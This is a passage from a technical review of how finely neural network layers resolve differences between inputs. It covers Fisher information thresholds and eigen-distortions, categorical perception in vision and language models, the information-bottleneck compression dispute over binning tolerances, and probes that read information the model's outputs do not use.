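A layer may detect some combinations of pixel changes much more easily than others. For an image, the Fisher information is a matrix with a row and a column for each pixel. The layer most easily detects changes along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and least easily those along the eigenvector with the smallest. The threshold along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the smallest is 1, a change along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue has to be ten times as strong as one along the other to be equally detectable.

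In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Berardino, Ballé and colleagues tested whether people find the same changes easy and hard to see. The matrix is too large to store, since an image of 500 by 500 pixels would need 62.5 billion entries, but one can multiply it by an image without writing it out. Repeatedly multiplying random noise by the matrix amplifies the most detectable change more than any other, until almost nothing else is left. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the matrix's diagonal and repeating the process gives the least detectable change.

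The researchers made both distortions for six photographs. In each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. Each distortion had 120 trials at varying strengths, and the threshold was the strength at which the person chose correctly 75% of the time. The score for a layer was the average logarithm of the ratio between people's thresholds for its least and most detectable distortions. The ratio is useful because the noise in a person's visual system is unknown, and if that noise raises all thresholds by the same factor, the factor cancels.

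For VGG16, an image-recognition network, ten observers' thresholds matched the early layers better than the deeper ones. People saw the distortions to which the deeper layers were most sensitive more easily than the equivalent distortions for early layers, but in general this was also true of the distortions to which the deeper layers were least sensitive. The deeper layers were therefore relatively insensitive to some changes that people could see quite well.

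A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models trained to predict people's ratings of distorted images. A generic convolutional network with 436,908 parameters predicted ratings of new images slightly better than a 12-parameter model of early vision, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82. But the small model did much better on the eigen-distortions. Even the early layers of VGG16, which were not trained on ratings, did somewhat better on them than the generic network. The ratings cover only the kinds of distortion in the dataset, while eigen-distortions test each model where its predictions are most extreme.

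The score uses only people's thresholds, so it tests whether a model picks the right directions but not whether it predicts the right ratio between their thresholds. It also measures agreement with human vision rather than resolution. A layer may fail the test because it detects changes that no person can see. Adversarial examples show that networks often detect such changes, since these are images that a network misclassifies because of alterations people can't perceive.

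### Finer resolution at category boundaries

Thresholds can also differ from one stimulus to another. English speakers tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they tell apart two versions of "ba" that differ physically by the same amount. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that a network trained to classify should develop it too. If x is the position of an input on a line between two categories, the harm that noise does to classification is approximately

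½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here F_code is the Fisher information about x in the hidden state, F_cat measures how quickly the probability of each category changes with x, and p(x) is how common inputs at x are. F_cat is large near the boundary between the categories, so a network reduces the harm most by making its hidden states more sensitive to x there.

To test this, they built sequences of images that gradually turn one handwritten digit into another. They made the intermediate images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, by decoding points between the compressed versions of the two digits. The Fisher information is hard to calculate in deep networks, so as a stand-in they used the cosine distance between the hidden states of neighbouring images, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

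In a network with two hidden layers, the distances along a sequence of images from 4 to 9 were roughly equal before training. After training, they peaked where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. Without the flat curve before training, the peak could have come from a large jump between two of the images, which need not be evenly spaced. The researchers then averaged over 1,650 digit pairs in a network with three hidden layers and found the peak in every layer, with the strongest in the deepest. They had started with 4,500 pairs but excluded sequences that resembled a third digit partway through or had a boundary too close to one end, so the result applies to pairs of digits with a clean transition between them.

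A deeper network trained on photographs of cats and dogs had no such peak in its first layers. The distances there mainly followed visible changes in the images, such as a tongue appearing. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far enough apart to distinguish only if they lay on opposite sides of the boundary between cats and dogs. That layer's resolution is fine at the boundary and coarse elsewhere, so a single figure would not describe it accurately.

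Cosine distance isn't always a good stand-in for d′. If a hidden state changes from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), its direction stays the same, so the cosine distance is zero. But the state has moved by 0.5, which gives a d′ of 1 with the noise from the earlier example. For small steps, cosine distance also grows with the square of the step, as d′² does, so a peak four times as high as its surroundings suggests a threshold only half as large.

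Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, compared cosine distance with Fisher information on a sequence of 31 images running from a 4 to a 9. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They added noise to the last hidden layer, with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the square root of each unit's activation. Because the noise was independent between units, they could calculate the exact Fisher information by summing the units' contributions. The cosine distance followed almost the same curve, up to an overall scale factor. They got similar results for a sequence from a 1 to a 7 and for a network with four hidden layers.

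The check is convincing evidence of where the peak is in these networks, but not of the curve's height, because the researchers rescaled the cosine distance to fit the Fisher information before comparing them. It also covers only independent noise in one layer. Noise added earlier in the network would be correlated between units by the time it reached the last hidden layer, and the researchers acknowledge that the simple sum would then no longer work.

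### Comparing the sensitivity of whole layers

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use the same mathematics to compare layers. They choose a set of directions in which an image may change, calculate the pullback metric for those directions at each image, and average it over the dataset. For fixed noise, this average gives the expected d′² for any mixture of small changes in the chosen directions.

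Their score, S-RAS, compares two of these averages. It is 1 if both layers are equally sensitive in every direction, and falls as the ratios between their sensitivities move away from 1. For example, if one layer's d′² is twice the other's in every direction, the score is 0.5.

As a first test, they trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared eight layers in each pair of networks. A match was correct if the layer at the same depth in the other network got the highest score, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The accuracy was:

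| Version of S-RAS | Random directions | Directions in which the images vary most |
|---|---|---|
| 16 directions | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| 768 directions | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 768 directions, overall sensitivity removed | 55.7% | 78.1% |

Linear CKA, which uses the hidden states themselves, scored 94.4%. Procrustes, which also uses the hidden states but rotates one set to fit the other, scored only 66.0%. S-RAS therefore scored slightly below the best existing measure. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani present the test as a check that their measure behaves sensibly.

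The last row of the table is the most relevant to resolution. Without the layers' overall sensitivity, accuracy dropped by 16 to 29 points, so a good part of what identified a layer was the scale of its responses. Rescaling the units showed that this scale can change without affecting what the network computes. The scale was probably similar across these ten networks because they had the same design and training, but it may not be similar across networks of different kinds.

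S-RAS does measure something that activation-based scores miss. If the hidden states for one group of images all shift by the same amount, the distances between groups change and so can CKA, but the response to a small change in any one image stays the same. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used differences in sensitivity between two groups of trained networks to design small deformations of images. On new images, these deformations separated the two groups of networks by 1.10, compared with 0.43 for deformations from random contrasts and 0.03 when the group labels were shuffled. The calculation from infinitesimal changes was therefore a useful guide to the effect of finite ones, at least for smooth deformations of images.

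### A network has no noise of its own

Since a trained network normally gives the same hidden state every time it receives the same input, the absolute threshold depends on how much noise the investigator adds. Berardino and colleagues assume noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every unit, which makes the Fisher information equal to the pullback metric. This is convenient, but no property of the network makes 1 a better choice than any other value.

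In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found in their general search had states 0.620 apart. If every component has noise of 0.1, d′ is 6.2, and the observer almost never confuses the two prompts. With noise of 1, d′ is 0.62, and the observer, when shown both, mixes them up about a third of the time.

Relative sensitivity is more reliable than an absolute threshold, because doubling the noise in every unit halves d′ for all changes and leaves the ratios between them the same. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses such ratios to compare models. For each model, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between the model's sensitivities to two distortions, and it searches for the pair of distortions for which this value varies most across a set of models. Multiplying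 a model's Fisher information by any constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

They then adjusted the strengths of the two distortions until a given model was equally sensitive to both. If people's thresholds are proportional to the model's, the two distorted images should look equally distorted. For one simplified model of early vision, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible, so the model's relative sensitivities were wrong. The researchers judged the visibility of the distortions by eye rather than in a formal experiment.

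But relative sensitivity ignores overall scale, as CKA does, so it can't show which of two layers has the finer resolution.

The ratios also stay the same only if the noise changes by the same factor everywhere. Suppose one change to the stimulus moves the first unit at a rate of 3, and another moves the second unit at a rate of 4. The second change is easier to detect if both units have equal noise, but the first is easier if the second unit has twice as much noise as the first. Assuming that noise grows with a unit's activation, as in the check on handwritten digits, can therefore affect which changes appear most detectable.

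Brain recordings, unlike artificial networks, contain noise that can be measured, and using its pattern can help identify where a recording came from. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to identify which of six visual areas in the mouse cortex a recording came from, based on neurons' responses to striped patterns. They were right 45.8% of the time when they used the measured noise, 22.2% when they ignored it, and 28.8% with CKA. Guessing would give 16.7%. In a harder task, identifying the depth of a recording within the primary visual area, using the noise raised accuracy from 29.3% to 46.6%, but CKA did slightly better (48.3%).

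Some networks do involve randomness, which could supply the noise. Dropout disturbs hidden states during training, but developers usually turn it off when the network is in use. A language model also normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives a pullback metric that measures how much a small change in the last hidden state alters these probabilities. The observer here sees only the chosen token.

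Suppose only two tokens are possible. The Fisher information about the gap between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the threshold is about five times as high when the model is nearly certain. Sampling noise is less arbitrary than a σ that the investigator picks, but it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less random. A threshold based on this noise also captures only differences that affect the next token.

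### Text changes in whole tokens

Text can't change by tiny amounts the way an image's brightness can. But a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can calculate how the hidden states respond to tiny changes in those numbers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) does this for the final hidden state to estimate how much each token in a prompt influences the prediction. Calculating the full Jacobian for one token takes as many backward passes through the model as the hidden state has components, often several thousand. The method therefore usually calculates the effect along only one chosen direction in the hidden state, which takes one pass.

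The resulting Fisher information is well defined, but it describes inputs that the model never receives. The vocabulary has a finite number of embeddings with gaps between them, and the response to a tiny change in an embedding may not predict the response to replacing one token with another. Suppose that a unit computes x² and that the only two tokens have embeddings of 0 and 1. At 0, the unit's rate of change is zero, so the Fisher information is zero and the predicted threshold is infinite. But replacing the first token with the second changes the unit's output by 1, which gives a d′ of 2 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

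One solution is to calculate d′ directly from the hidden states of two real texts, without a Jacobian. With equal and independent noise in every component, d′ is the distance between the states divided by σ. This works for any pair of texts, but it is the same as the geometric view with distance measured in units of σ.

Measuring resolution also requires choosing which texts to compare. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani stress that changing the family of perturbations changes the scientific question. In their mouse recordings, they identified the visual area more often from sensitivity to the spacing and position of the stripes (50.0%) than from sensitivity to all three properties, including orientation (45.8%). A measurement for a language model could likewise specify a family of real edits, such as replacing one number with another in an otherwise identical sentence. The question would then be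 how finely a layer resolves numbers in such sentences, which has a definite answer once one also fixes the noise and the criterion.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used a family of this kind. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences, averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences, and measured the cosine distances between the averages. He compared two descriptions of these distances in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, distance depends only on the ratio between two numbers, so 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The second adds a fixed amount to that distance when one number has one digit and the other has two.

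The second description fitted better in all six models, in every layer he had chosen for the main analysis, but the improvement in rank correlation was small, between 0.023 and 0.087. The improvement was much larger, between 0.162 and 0.476, for numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. The change in the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 represents both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still showed the effect.

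Cacioli reports that this effect is absent at control points such as 15 and 150, where the number of digits stays the same, and at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures. At 150, the extra term still improved the correlation by 0.012 to 0.042 in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, so "absent" is a little strong. But the improvement was far larger at 100, so the main result stands.

These distances show that 9 and 10 are easier to tell apart than their ratio would suggest, but they don't give a threshold, which also depends on noise. The variation between sentences could have served as that noise, since whatever reads the hidden state has to recognise a number in many contexts, but averaging over the sentences removed most of that variation.

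A threshold for the model's own answers is also hard to measure. Cacioli asked the models which of two numbers was larger, and decided in advance to treat d′ as uninformative if they were right at least 99% or at most 51% of the time. Near-perfect scores mean the test is too easy to show how small a difference the model can detect, and near-chance scores may mean the model is failing at the question rather than at telling the numbers apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that its two models' hidden states for lengths of time and distances in space followed a regular logarithmic scale, even though the models did no better than chance when comparing those quantities.

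## How the chosen tolerance decides the result

Researchers who measure a threshold must choose how much noise to add, and those who count hidden states must choose how wide to make the bins. These choices proved important in a dispute that began in 2017 over whether training makes a network's layers lose information about their inputs. Several groups measured almost the same small network and disagreed, largely because their tolerances differed.

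The quantity in dispute was mutual information. If X is the input and T is a layer's hidden state, it is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the state and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. In a deterministic network the input fixes the state, so if the states are discrete, H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(T). For a set of equally likely inputs, this is the same as the resolution H[s] that Song and colleagues calculated by counting the inputs that share a state.

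### The claim that training compresses the input

According to the information bottleneck theory, a good hidden state keeps the information in the input that helps predict the correct answer and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training produces such states without any explicit incentive.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main evidence came from a network with five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. It learned to give a yes-or-no label to each of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits. The units used the activation function tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the researchers divided that range into 30 bins. They used the bins to estimate the layers' information about the label and the input throughout training, and averaged the estimates over 50 runs. *The Information Bottleneck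 Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* recounts that the information about the label rose quickly at first, and that the information about the input then fell slowly for most of the training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and argued that it explains why deep networks do well on new data.

Saxe and colleagues challenged all of these claims in 2018. They reproduced the compression with tanh, but a ReLU network performed about as well without its hidden layers compressing. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches of data, yet the tanh network also compressed when every step used all the data. It also compressed when it trained on only 30% of the data and overfitted badly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

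### Why the true quantity can't rise or fall

Neither side measured a change in the true mutual information. As with the exact count of shared states, H(T) is fixed at log₂ n for n different inputs when the activation function is invertible, as tanh is. For the 4,096 inputs in the 2017 experiment, H(T) is 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training, even in the layer with three units.

If the inputs vary continuously, the binned estimate grows without limit as the bins shrink, so the true value is infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a theorem that extends this to most common activation functions and to layers of any width.

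Training cannot change a value that doesn't depend on the weights, so any reported rise or fall must come from the estimator. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recalculated the binned estimates for the 2017 network with several bin sizes and got very different curves. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimates for all five hidden layers stayed close to 12 bits throughout almost all of training.

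A single tanh unit can show how bins turn a growing weight into a fall in information. Suppose the unit multiplies its input by a weight before applying tanh, and the four possible inputs are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2:

| Weight | Outputs | 30 bins | Bins 0.0001 wide | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4621172, 0.7615942, 0.9051483, 0.9640276 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0.9640276, 0.9993293, 0.9999877, 0.9999998 | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |

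With the larger weight, all four outputs are on the flat part of the tanh curve and fall in the last of the 30 bins. The unit therefore appears to have lost all information about which input it received, although the outputs are still different. ReLU has no flat part for positive numbers, so a larger weight spreads its positive outputs further apart.

### Clustering seen through bins

The estimate for the last hidden layer fell towards the end of training at every bin size that Goldfeld and colleagues plotted, so the fall still needed an explanation. A shortage of bins can't have caused it, because even with three units, 30 bins per unit give 27,000 cells for 4,096 inputs.

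To study the fall without using bins, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks in which mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. They added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of β to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and measurement. They then checked that these networks resembled ordinary ones. On MNIST's 10,000 validation images, an image classifier made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with β at 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. For small β, the hidden states were also similar to those of the network without noise.

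Their simplest example has one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread apart. Then the three from the first class reach the flat part of the curve and come together again, one after another. When β is 0.01, the information rises and then dips twice, around training steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the second and third outputs merge with the first. The information is 2 bits when the noise leaves all four outputs distinct, and 0.81 bits when the three from the first class have merged.

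When β is much larger, the noise blurs the three outputs together from the start, so the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. The unit learns the same kind of solution in both cases, but a researcher would report compression with a small tolerance and none with a large one.

The full network behaved in the same way. With the noise level β at 0.005, the states in the last hidden layer first spread out, and the mutual information rose. The states then gathered into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. With β doubled to 0.01, the states still clustered, but the information hardly fell, so most of the effect at the centre of the dispute disappeared.

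Clustering was also unnecessary for good performance. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weights from growing, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without it. Late in training, the loss on new data kept rising only in the network that compressed. These results come from one small task, but they are direct evidence against the claim that networks generalise because they compress.

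### What binned estimates are good for

Goldfeld and colleagues argue that binned entropy is still useful as a measure of clustering. It is high when the states spread over many cells and low when they gather in a few. In their noisy networks, it followed the same trends as the mutual information, though with different values, and it takes far less computation. On this view, the 2017 study measured a real change in the hidden states but wrongly called it a change in mutual information.

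Geiger agrees that the estimates describe geometry but points out that they can also fall when the whole set of states shrinks, which has the same effect as widening the bins. Adding noise for the measurement, or smoothing each state into a small bell curve, gives the same kind of estimate, and the width of the noise or curve acts as the bin width. Results from different estimators therefore can't directly confirm or contradict one another. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's table of earlier work, six report compression, five report none and nine report mixed results, but the experiments used such different tolerances that these counts are weak evidence about networks.

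The case for binned entropy is also much weaker for wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues applied it to an ordinary MNIST classifier without added noise, using only two bins per unit. Almost all 10,000 images still had their own cell in every layer throughout training, because two images share a cell only if they fall in the same bin for every unit, and a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ cells. Yet the images did cluster in the last two layers, where distances between images of the same digit became clearly smaller than distances between images of different digits. For a layer of this size, comparing the distances directly is the better test of clustering.

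### Bins that adapt to the layer

ReLU activations are also hard to bin because they have no upper limit, and so no natural range to divide. Saxe and colleagues used a single range that ran up to the largest activation seen during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. With a single range, all the activations of a layer sometimes fell in the lowest bin. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins for a ReLU network, poor binning made some later layers appear to have more information about the label than earlier ones. The true information cannot increase in this way, since each layer is computed from the one before.

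Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer at each stage of training, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They trained 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some compressed, some gained information about the input, and some did neither. Averaged over all 50, information about the input stayed nearly constant during training, which may be why other researchers had seen no compression with ReLU. Networks with several other activation functions that have no upper limit did compress on average. The results were similar when the researchers added noise in proportion to each layer's largest activation. In one network, two hidden layers compressed with this proportional noise but not with fixed noise.

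This is good evidence that compression doesn't require an activation function that flattens out at both ends. It gives little support to the original theory, because compression in the hidden layers didn't correlate significantly with accuracy. Compression in the output layer did, but an output layer naturally settles on fewer patterns as a classifier becomes more confident.

With adaptive bins, shrinking a whole layer doesn't change the estimate, which is an advantage because a layer's scale is arbitrary. But the bins become narrower where activations crowd together, which in Geiger's view makes the results particularly hard to interpret. In a layer with a single unit and no repeated values, bins with equal counts always give the same entropy, however tightly the states cluster. The entropy can fall only if values repeat exactly, as ReLU's zeros do, or if the way units vary together changes.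 Fixed and adaptive bins can therefore give opposite results for the same layer, even when both are calculated correctly.

### Making the tolerance part of the network

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with networks that, during training, rounded each activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values before passing it on. If two inputs had the same rounded state, the next layer received the same numbers for both, so the network itself had merged them, not the measurement.

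They used the 2017 task and treated its 4,096 inputs as the whole population, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The last hidden layer and the output layer both compressed with tanh, but only the output layer did with ReLU. The results reported by both sides of the dispute therefore also occur without estimation error. However, some narrow ReLU layers compressed slightly in a network trained on MNIST, so the activation function isn't the only factor.

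Someone still has to choose the tolerance, now by deciding how many values each activation may take. With 16 values instead of 256, more of the layers lost information, and the results looked like those of the earlier binned studies. Accuracy was also slightly lower, which Lorenzen and colleagues take as a sign that binning had discarded information vital to the network. But 16 values are coarser than the 30 bins of the 2017 study, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network needed differences smaller than those bins.

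Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units output only 0 or 1, the coarsest possible output. A layer of D such units has 2ᴰ possible states, so no one has to choose a bin width. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input had fallen at least 25% from its peak by the last 50 rounds of training. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, which suggests that it had reduced the images to roughly one pattern per digit.

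Their measure counts any fall from the highest point, though, even one at the very beginning. In the networks they show in detail, the highest point came in the first round of training. Random starting weights give a binary network random patterns, which are easy to tell apart. In a network with continuous activations, small starting weights put most activations near zero, where they share a few bins, so a binned estimate starts low and rises at first. Part of the early rise in the older studies may therefore be another effect of binning.

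The link between compression and accuracy was again inconsistent. The rank correlation between the final information about the input and accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one design trained on MNIST to 0.86 for another trained on pictures of clothing. A negative correlation means that networks that compressed more were more accurate. As Nothnagel and Geiger point out, a layer can have little information about its input because it has discarded irrelevant details or because it has lost details that the task requires.

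### How many inputs a count needs

Even with binary units, counting states can give a badly wrong answer if the inputs are a sample from a larger population. Nothnagel and Geiger showed this with artificial data of known entropy. They drew 1,000 samples of D independent random binary digits, calculated the entropy from how often each pattern occurred, and repeated this 20 times for each D from 1 to 20.

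For fair coin flips, the true entropy of D units is D bits. The estimate was close to this for narrow layers, began to fall short at about eight units, and then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The expected shortfall is about 0.2 bits at eight units, 0.8 at ten and 10 at twenty. Twenty units have about a million possible patterns, so 1,000 samples will nearly all be different and the estimate will be close to log₂ 1,000. It would be practically the same for thirty units or a hundred.

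Nothnagel and Geiger conclude from theoretical results on entropy estimation that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary units and 10,000 for ten. This is a severe limit, because ordinary layers have hundreds or thousands of units. They acknowledge that it excludes some of their own measurements on the 2017 task, where they had about 800 validation inputs and layers of eight and ten units.

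They also apply the limit to Lorenzen and colleagues' work. Eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible states, and a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ samples. The criticism is fair for MNIST, if the aim is to describe handwritten digits in general, but not for the 2017 task. That task has only 4,096 possible inputs, the strings of 12 binary digits, and Lorenzen and colleagues used all of them, so they had no larger population to estimate. Likewise, a count over 10,000 images describes exactly how a layer separates those images. It becomes an unreliable estimate only when someone uses it to describe images that the network hasn't seen.

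### Reporting a curve or a real source of noise

No bin width is correct for every purpose, so the safest approach is to report a curve of resolution against tolerance. The tolerance should range from so small that every input is separate to so large that all inputs merge, as Marsili and Roudi's time bins did. The report also has to include the number of inputs and the scale of the hidden states.

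Such curves can test a claim that training lowered a layer's resolution. If the curve after training is below the earlier one at every tolerance, the claim holds for those inputs whichever tolerance is chosen. If the curves cross, it holds only for some tolerances. They would cross for Goldfeld and colleagues' single tanh unit, which at the end of training separates fewer inputs at a small tolerance than it did midway through, but separates the two classes better at a large one.

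A single tolerance is enough when it matches noise or rounding already present in the network. The 256 levels in Lorenzen and colleagues' networks meet this condition, as does the noise that Goldfeld and colleagues included in training. Noise that an investigator adds only for the measurement does not, because the network otherwise runs without it.

Researchers can still choose the size of real noise for convenience. Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes used more noise than was best for the network's performance, because estimating the mutual information takes more samples when the noise level β is smaller. For one plot, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that adding more didn't change the result. Deployed models already have small numerical variations, which could provide a tolerance that doesn't depend on what is easy to estimate.

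## Whether the model uses the differences that can be read

A probe may read a difference between hidden states that has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the difference, an investigator has to either compare the hidden states with the outputs the model computes from them, or change a hidden state and record what happens to the output.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how little a comparison with the model's answers can establish. Let Z be a property of the input, R the final hidden state, S the scores that the model computes from R for the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Then

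H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

Each term is the uncertainty about Z that remains after making the best possible use of R, S or Ẑ. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so the uncertainty cannot decrease at either step. If a probe of R is right more often than the model, the scores may lack information that the state has, or they may have it even though a wrong answer gets the highest score.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the scores lose nothing. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is equal to Z:

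| Z | State R | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model is wrong whenever Z is 1, but a probe of R is right in all of those cases. The score for answer 1 also determines Z exactly. H(Z|R) and H(Z|S) are both 0, while H(Z|Ẑ) is 1 bit. The model loses the information only when it picks the highest score, and adding 1.5 to the score for answer 1 would make every answer right.

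Whether the model uses the difference in this example depends on whether its output is the highest-scoring answer or one sampled in proportion to the usual probabilities. With sampling, it answers 1 about 27% of the time when Z is 1 and 12% of the time when Z is 0. Recording only the highest-scoring answer would miss this difference.

### Errors that a probe gets right

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) found many such errors in a memory task. Each prompt assigned a word to one key and, after some filler text, another word to a second key. After more filler, the model had to give the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word. On those trials, a linear probe of the final layer picked the right word from about 50 possible words 74% of the time.

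Karim and colleagues call the information in the hidden state "available" and the information in the chosen answer "used". They treat the ratio of used to available information as a measure of how well the model routes information to its output. In the example above, that ratio is zero even though the scores contain all the information, so a low ratio doesn't show that the right word failed to reach the scores. In this task, taking the model's second-ranked word might have worked as well as the probe.

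Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that paired six names with six words and then asked for the word paired with one of the names. They trained one decoder on the model's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 possible words, then tested both on prompts with different wording. On the 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the state decoder had no detectable advantage. Its average log loss was 0.007 higher than the score decoder's, with a 95% interval from 0.162 lower to 0.179 higher.

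This is weak evidence that the scores contain everything in the state. The state decoder was right on only 14% of these prompts and the score decoder on 18%, while picking one of the six words in the prompt at random would give 17%. Early in the model's training, the score decoder beat the state decoder by 1.81. Ideal decoders could not produce that result, because the state determines the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that the change of wording and the small training set, with 20 examples per word, limit the comparison. In a separate test, they selected a layer using other data, and a probe of that layer recovered the right word on 95% of the model's errors. The information was clearly somewhere in the model, but how much of it the scores contain is still unknown.

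There is better evidence of a loss before the scores in Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. They asked five speech models to name the emotion in a recording from four options, using two collections of recordings. For one model, Phi-4-MM, on one of the collections, they found:

| What they scored | Accuracy |
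|---|---|
| The model's answer | 27.9% |
| The best linear rule for combining the four option scores | 35.4% |
| A linear probe of the hidden state at the same token | 72.2% |

Across all ten combinations of model and collection, the models' answers were right 47.4% of the time on average and the probes' 75.2%. Guessing would give about 25%. Recombining the four scores helps only a little, so most of the gap arises between the hidden state and the scores. The models also lose information when choosing between the scores, since adding a fixed correction to each option's score, like the 1.5 in the example, improved the answers in every combination.

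At this last step, one can even prove that a model doesn't use a difference. The ranking of the four options depends on only three directions in the state, just as a linear probe's output depends on only a few. A difference at right angles to all three can't change the ranking, but it can still affect the scores of other tokens, which may be why Fedzechkina and colleagues could read so much from a few dozen logits. The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers, because later layers can turn a difference in almost any direction into one that affects the scores.

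### Moving a hidden state until the output changes

For earlier layers, researchers change the hidden state and see how the rest of the model responds. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that small changes to an early hidden state in GPT-2 had almost no effect on its final layer, but that the effect rose suddenly as the changes got larger. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this held for other models.

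They recorded the hidden states a and b that the first layer produced at the last token of each of two prompts. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing a with the blend a + t(b − a), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. For each blend, they measured how far the final-layer state was from the one in the unaltered run.

If the model responded in proportion to the change, this distance would rise in a straight line. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the distance in Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then stayed nearly flat again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the regions of hidden states that produce them stable regions.

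Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus seem to come from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

They also compared similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust". These gave nearly straight lines, which they interpret as a sign that both states lie in one stable region. The curves alone don't establish this, because they show each distance as a share of the distance at t = 1. A straight line shows that the output changed steadily, but not that the total change was small, and untrained models produce straight lines too.

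A blend can change the length of a hidden state as well as its direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore rotate the state and keep its length constant:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

Here u is the direction under test, with any part parallel to a removed and the rest scaled to length 1. If a is (10, 0) and u is (0, 1), rotating a by 30° toward u gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10.

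They rotated the state after layer 2 at the last token of short web texts and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median distance over 30 texts exceeds a cutoff. It is a kind of discrimination threshold for the later layers.

The investigator again chooses the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested directions in pairs and set a separate threshold for each pair, at half the largest median response that the less sensitive direction could produce. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. Plateau-breaking angles from different pairs therefore aren't directly comparable.

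### Correcting noise or ignoring a difference

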